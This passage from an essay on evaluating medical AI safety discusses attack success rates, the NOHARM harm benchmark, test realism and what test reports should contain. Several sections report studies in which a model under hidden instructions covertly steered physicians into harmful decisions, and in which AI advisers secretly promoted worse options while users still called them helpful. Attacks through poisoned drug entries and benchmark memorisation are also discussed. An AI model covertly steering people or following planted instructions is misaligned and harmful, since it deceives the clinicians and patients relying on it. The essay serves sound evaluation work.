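
### Why attack rates depend on effort

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on how many rounds the attacker gets. Pan and colleagues reported 94% with up to five rounds per question. The rate would have been lower with one round and might have been higher with fifty.

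This makes improvements hard to judge. Suppose a developer adds a defence and the five-round success rate falls from 94% to 47%. If attempts were independent, the success rate of a single attempt would have fallen from about 43% to 12%, and an attacker who made 22 attempts instead of five would again succeed 94% of the time. The defence forces the attacker to make more attempts, which helps little unless each attempt is slow or risks detection. Testers should therefore publish success rates after one, five, 20 and 100 attempts, along with the attacking program's version and the information it had.

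To turn an attack rate into a rate of harm in practice, a hospital would also need to know how often attacks occur:

unsafe answers caused by attacks = conversations × share attacked × attack success rate

If one conversation in 100,000 were attacked and 94% of attacks succeeded, a million conversations would include about nine unsafe answers caused by attacks. If the model also made dangerous mistakes in 2% of ordinary conversations, there would be about 20,000 of those. But no test of the model can measure the share of conversations attacked, because that depends on who wants to harm the hospital and what they can reach. The share could be zero for years, then jump when somebody alters a drug entry that hundreds of doctors look up.

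### Do the test cases resemble clinical work?

A rate also depends on which cases the testers chose. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a review in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, examined whether robustness tests resemble situations that clinicians meet. This matters because adding implausible cases narrows the statistical interval without making the result more relevant to patients.

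*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* argues that medical robustness should cover more than resistance to attacks. Ordinary changes to a question, such as a different order of facts, an urgent tone or a different intended reader, may change a model's recommendation when the patient hasn't changed. Testers can find such variations in questions doctors have already asked and count how often each occurs.

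Even realistic written cases don't test how people interact with a model. In research described by the University of Oxford (2026), people who consulted LLMs about medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who used online searches or their own judgement. They often didn't know what information the model needed, and the replies mixed good advice with bad. *AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026), which appears to discuss the same study, reports accuracy above 95% in written tests but a correct diagnosis in only 35% of cases when real people used the chatbots. The two percentages may not come from identical tasks, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust any safety claim based only on complete, well-written cases.

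One reasonable objection to requiring realistic test inputs is that attackers need not write like typical patients. Someone who wants a model to recommend a dangerous drug will look for any input that works, however strange, so the rarity of such inputs in normal use doesn't protect the model. If testers excluded everything a normal patient would never write, they would exclude most attacks.

The reply is right about security, but it doesn't make every strange test useful. For an accidental error, testers should ask how often the input would occur. For an attack, they should ask whether someone with a plausible motive and level of access could deliver the input, and whether the result could hurt a patient. Lee and colleagues described such an attacker, who controls code in the patient's browser, in enough detail for readers to dispute how likely the attack is. The inverted exam questions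 in the DAS study, which ask a chatbot which options are not right, meet neither standard because they rarely occur in practice and an attacker would gain nothing by asking them.

### Harm in ordinary cases

NOHARM measures how often a model's advice could seriously harm a patient if a doctor treated it as a complete plan, with no attacker involved. The cases are based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. Researchers chose ten cases in each of ten specialties and altered details to protect patients' privacy. Eight LLMs then suggested thousands of possible actions, some good and some bad, which the team condensed to 4,249.

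Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or above, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or below. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The revised version from July 2026 covers 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and was 8.9% for GPT-5.5. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, so the typical dangerous answer contains sensible advice but lacks something important, such as an urgent test.

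The researchers also scored an empty answer, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. An empty answer can't recommend anything dangerous, so the harm must come from what it leaves out. GPT-5.5 made severe errors in about a quarter as many cases. Attack tests rarely include such a baseline, and without one it is hard to know whether withdrawing a tool would make patients safer.

The 8.9% rate for GPT-5.5 and the 94% rate in the DAS study measure different risks. NOHARM counts cases in which nobody tried to mislead the model, while the DAS study counts questions on which an attack program eventually succeeded. A hospital worried about everyday advice should give NOHARM more weight. If it imports outside documents or lets the assistant prepare orders, it also needs attack tests, because a good NOHARM score is no evidence that the model can resist hidden instructions.

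#### Reading the rates correctly

The NOHARM researchers caution that their rates describe the selected cases and scoring system, not how often harm occurs in clinics. Reviewers chose clinically significant cases from questions on which a generalist had already sought help, so the cases are probably harder than most. The automated grader was also strict, often marking an action as missing when the answer only implied it, though a competent doctor might have filled the gap. But the researchers also added clarifying details to the cases, which may have made them easier than real charts. Multiplying the rate by a single factor cannot correct for all of these differences.

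People who cite these results often leave out these cautions. PPC Land, a news site, reported on an earlier version that leading models "produce severely harmful clinical recommendations" in up to 22.2% of cases, although the benchmark measures potential harm and most of the severe errors are omissions. Klaus and MacCarthy apply the current range to healthcare answers in general, but patients' questions are usually different from a doctor's question to a kidney specialist. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation of real patients' questions in which 5% to 13% of chatbot answers were unsafe, which is a better starting point for assessing a consumer product.

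The choice of grader matters too. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites work by Nasser, who found almost no agreement between LLMs on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though each model was consistent with itself. NOHARM's grader did much better, with a kappa of 0.804 against physicians' labels, compared with 0.784 between the physicians themselves. This is probably because its task is easier. It checks whether an answer includes particular actions that experts have already rated, without having to judge how harmful the answer is. A tester who asks a model for a harm score out of ten should use the score only to compare answers marked by that same model, and only after checking its scores against clinicians' judgments.

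### Comparing products and defences

Companies began advertising their NOHARM results within weeks. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, announced a win for Doximity, where he heads medical AI. Two weeks later, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) ranked the company's own tool first, ahead of Doximity and OpenEvidence, with the lowest severe-harm rate, 2.9%.

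*First, do NOHARM* found no statistically significant difference in severe harm among the four clinical tools, which isn't surprising with 100 underlying cases. A rate of 2.9% corresponds to about three cases, and three in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. A hospital choosing between these products would do better to compare their prices, logs and performance on its own cases. The finding that the clinical tools did better as a group than general-purpose models has stronger support, because the study compared several systems of each kind on the same cases.

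Even that comparison depends on the prompt. General-purpose models did best when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while many clinical tools did better without that prompt, probably because their makers had already given them detailed instructions. Using the same prompt for every product can therefore favour one kind. Buyers should test each product the way their clinicians would use it.

Access to the questions could also distort a ranking. The NOHARM team released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they built two systems with access to the public answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the products showed that pattern, which is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the released cases.

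Claims about defences need the same care. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai in which brief reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The rate fell in 19 of 20 models, so the benefit probably isn't limited to one product. But about one choice in ten was still potentially harmful with the reminders. The experiment also used prepared instructions and involved no patients, so it couldn't measure patient outcomes.

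A hospital would need about 430 independent cases with the reminder and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size in its own model. It would usually need fewer if it used the same cases in both conditions. The hospital should also count omissions, because a reminder that makes the model more cautious could also make it leave out treatment the patient needs.

Adding a second model as a reviewer is another popular defence. In the NOHARM study, teams of models did not always beat the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model giving the final answer. Scores rose 2.6 percentage points more when a model reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own. Saying only that a system uses two models is therefore too vague to support a claim of improvement, and a vendor should name both models and the order in which they work.

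### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Vendors can respond to almost any bad test result by pointing out that a doctor makes the final decision. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested that safeguard. In the experiment, 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions), made a series of decisions about anonymised cases. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one that had it steer them towards the correct options and one that had it steer them towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand on which options were which.

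| | Aligned model | Hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% interval of 43 to 51. The study covered 2,485 decisions, about 11 per physician, whereas many attack tests use tiny samples. More experienced physicians showed no clear advantage.

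Some physicians probably resisted the hostile model better than others. If each physician made five or six decisions with it, and each decision had an independent 49% chance of being harmful, about 98% of physicians would have made at least one harmful decision. The actual figure was 84%, so the harmful decisions were concentrated among certain physicians or cases. A hospital can't use this finding to choose reviewers because nobody yet knows how the more resistant physicians differed from the rest.

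Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study suspected systematic steering. Individual patients therefore have little protection, but a hospital has a slightly better chance of noticing the problem because it can collect reports from many physicians. If each affected physician independently had a 26% chance of reporting something odd, ten of them would produce at least one report about 95% of the time. In practice, the chance of detection would be much lower because only about 5% of Stanford's users give feedback, and staff would have to take a vague complaint seriously.

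The experiment shows that physicians' expertise and final authority are not enough to make a hostile model safe. It doesn't establish that physicians accept half of all AI errors. The hostile model pursued a harmful goal throughout the conversation, which an assistant that has read one false drug entry usually doesn't do. The physicians also worked on test cases, without the nurses and pharmacists who might question an order. And because both conditions involved AI, the comparison doesn't show how well the physicians would have decided without it.

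Evidence on ordinary errors supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In the Kenyan clinics, harmful recommendations reached the final notes in 67 of 115 cases. Outside medicine, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Two of the three advisers covertly promoted a worse option. In the purchasing scenarios, they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, and 79% to 87% of participants still called them helpful.

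Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a randomised study that accompanied NOHARM, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, with different levels of access to AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their scores, but many left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's answers. Those who used the model sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

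The two physician studies suggest that human review is unreliable in both directions, so a hospital should measure it like any other defence. Staff could insert known errors into simulated cases and count how many the reviewers catch. They should also check whether reviewers feel free to disagree with the model. Researchers found that doctors who go against AI advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

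### Evidence for safety in care

To claim that an assistant is safe in care, a hospital needs to know how patients fare when clinicians use it, compared with how they would fare without it. The University of Oxford's account recommends testing in the real world before deployment, as with new medicines. The best design would be to randomly assign clinics or doctors to work with or without the assistant, then count missed diagnoses, drug injuries and deaths.

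Such a trial has to be large because serious harm is uncommon. Suppose 1% of patients suffer a serious injury under usual care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%, researchers would need about 43,000 patients in each group, and more if they randomised whole clinics. They could detect a change in doctors' decisions much sooner, but would then need other evidence that those decisions affect patients.

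Even a perfect trial wouldn't show that the assistant can withstand an attack, because nobody could ethically attack it during a trial with real patients. A case for safety therefore has to combine trial or monitoring data on ordinary use with attack tests on a separate copy. It should also include limits on the damage from failures that both miss. An assistant that can only search records needs less evidence than one that can prepare a prescription.

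### What a test report should contain

A reader should be able to tell from a test report which claim it supports and repeat the test on the next version. At a minimum, testers should state:

- the exact system, including the model and its date, the system prompt, search settings, document library and permissions, and the date of the test
- where the cases came from, how many were independent, how often each was repeated, and whether any were public
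- what counted as a failure, how harmful each failure could be, and who decided
- for an attack, what the attacker could see and change, how many attempts it had, and how success rose with more attempts
- the results of the matched controls
- how well the grader agreed with clinicians, especially on the most dangerous cases
- counts and 95% intervals that allow for repeats, along with the worst individual failures
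- how many responses the testers excluded and why
- who paid for the test, and what it didn't cover.

Excluding invalid responses can change a stress test's result. *No-Harm-Jury* used 2,849 valid responses to 3,000 questions, which leaves out 151, or 5%. If a model doesn't answer an urgent question, a hospital may want to count that as a failure.

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* shows that testers can cover some of these points briefly. It gives the version number and states that the test covers one decision, whether a synthetic patient needs prompt attention. It lists 640 serious and 260 benign cases, discloses that its developer builds clinical software, and warns that the scores don't show fitness for patient care. From the case counts, a reader can work out that 71% of the patients were seriously ill. In an ordinary clinic that proportion would be far lower, and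 a much larger share of the model's alarms would be false.

### When a report expires

The results apply only to the system tested. A new model, system prompt, search method, document library, permission or group of users makes the measured rates out of date. Some products change almost continuously. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) cites the company's benchmark result in October and says that the company refreshes its search index daily and uses physicians' edits to improve future answers. One company in the NOHARM study said it was updating its system during the test and asked for a repeat, so the researchers published both results.

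A report can also become outdated even if the product doesn't change. A revised guideline may make the answer key wrong, the test questions may leak into training data, or researchers may publish a stronger attack. The report should therefore have an expiry date as well as a list of changes that trigger a retest. Three to six months seems reasonable for a rented model, with high-risk questions rerun more often.

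Rerunning the tests needn't be expensive. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the project that runs NOHARM, estimates that a full run costs $125 to $400 for a large model, although heavy reasoning can raise the cost. Clinicians' time to check the results will usually cost more. Staff can start with the affected questions and a random sample of the others after a small change, but they should repeat the whole test, including the attacks, whenever the model changes.

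Failures from an expired report are still useful as test cases for the next version, but a few reruns without a failure don't prove that the vendor has fixed the problem. If the old model recommended thalidomide in five of five attacked conversations and the new one in none of five, the new model's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. About 60 runs without a failure would bring that limit below 5%, but a differently worded attack might still work.
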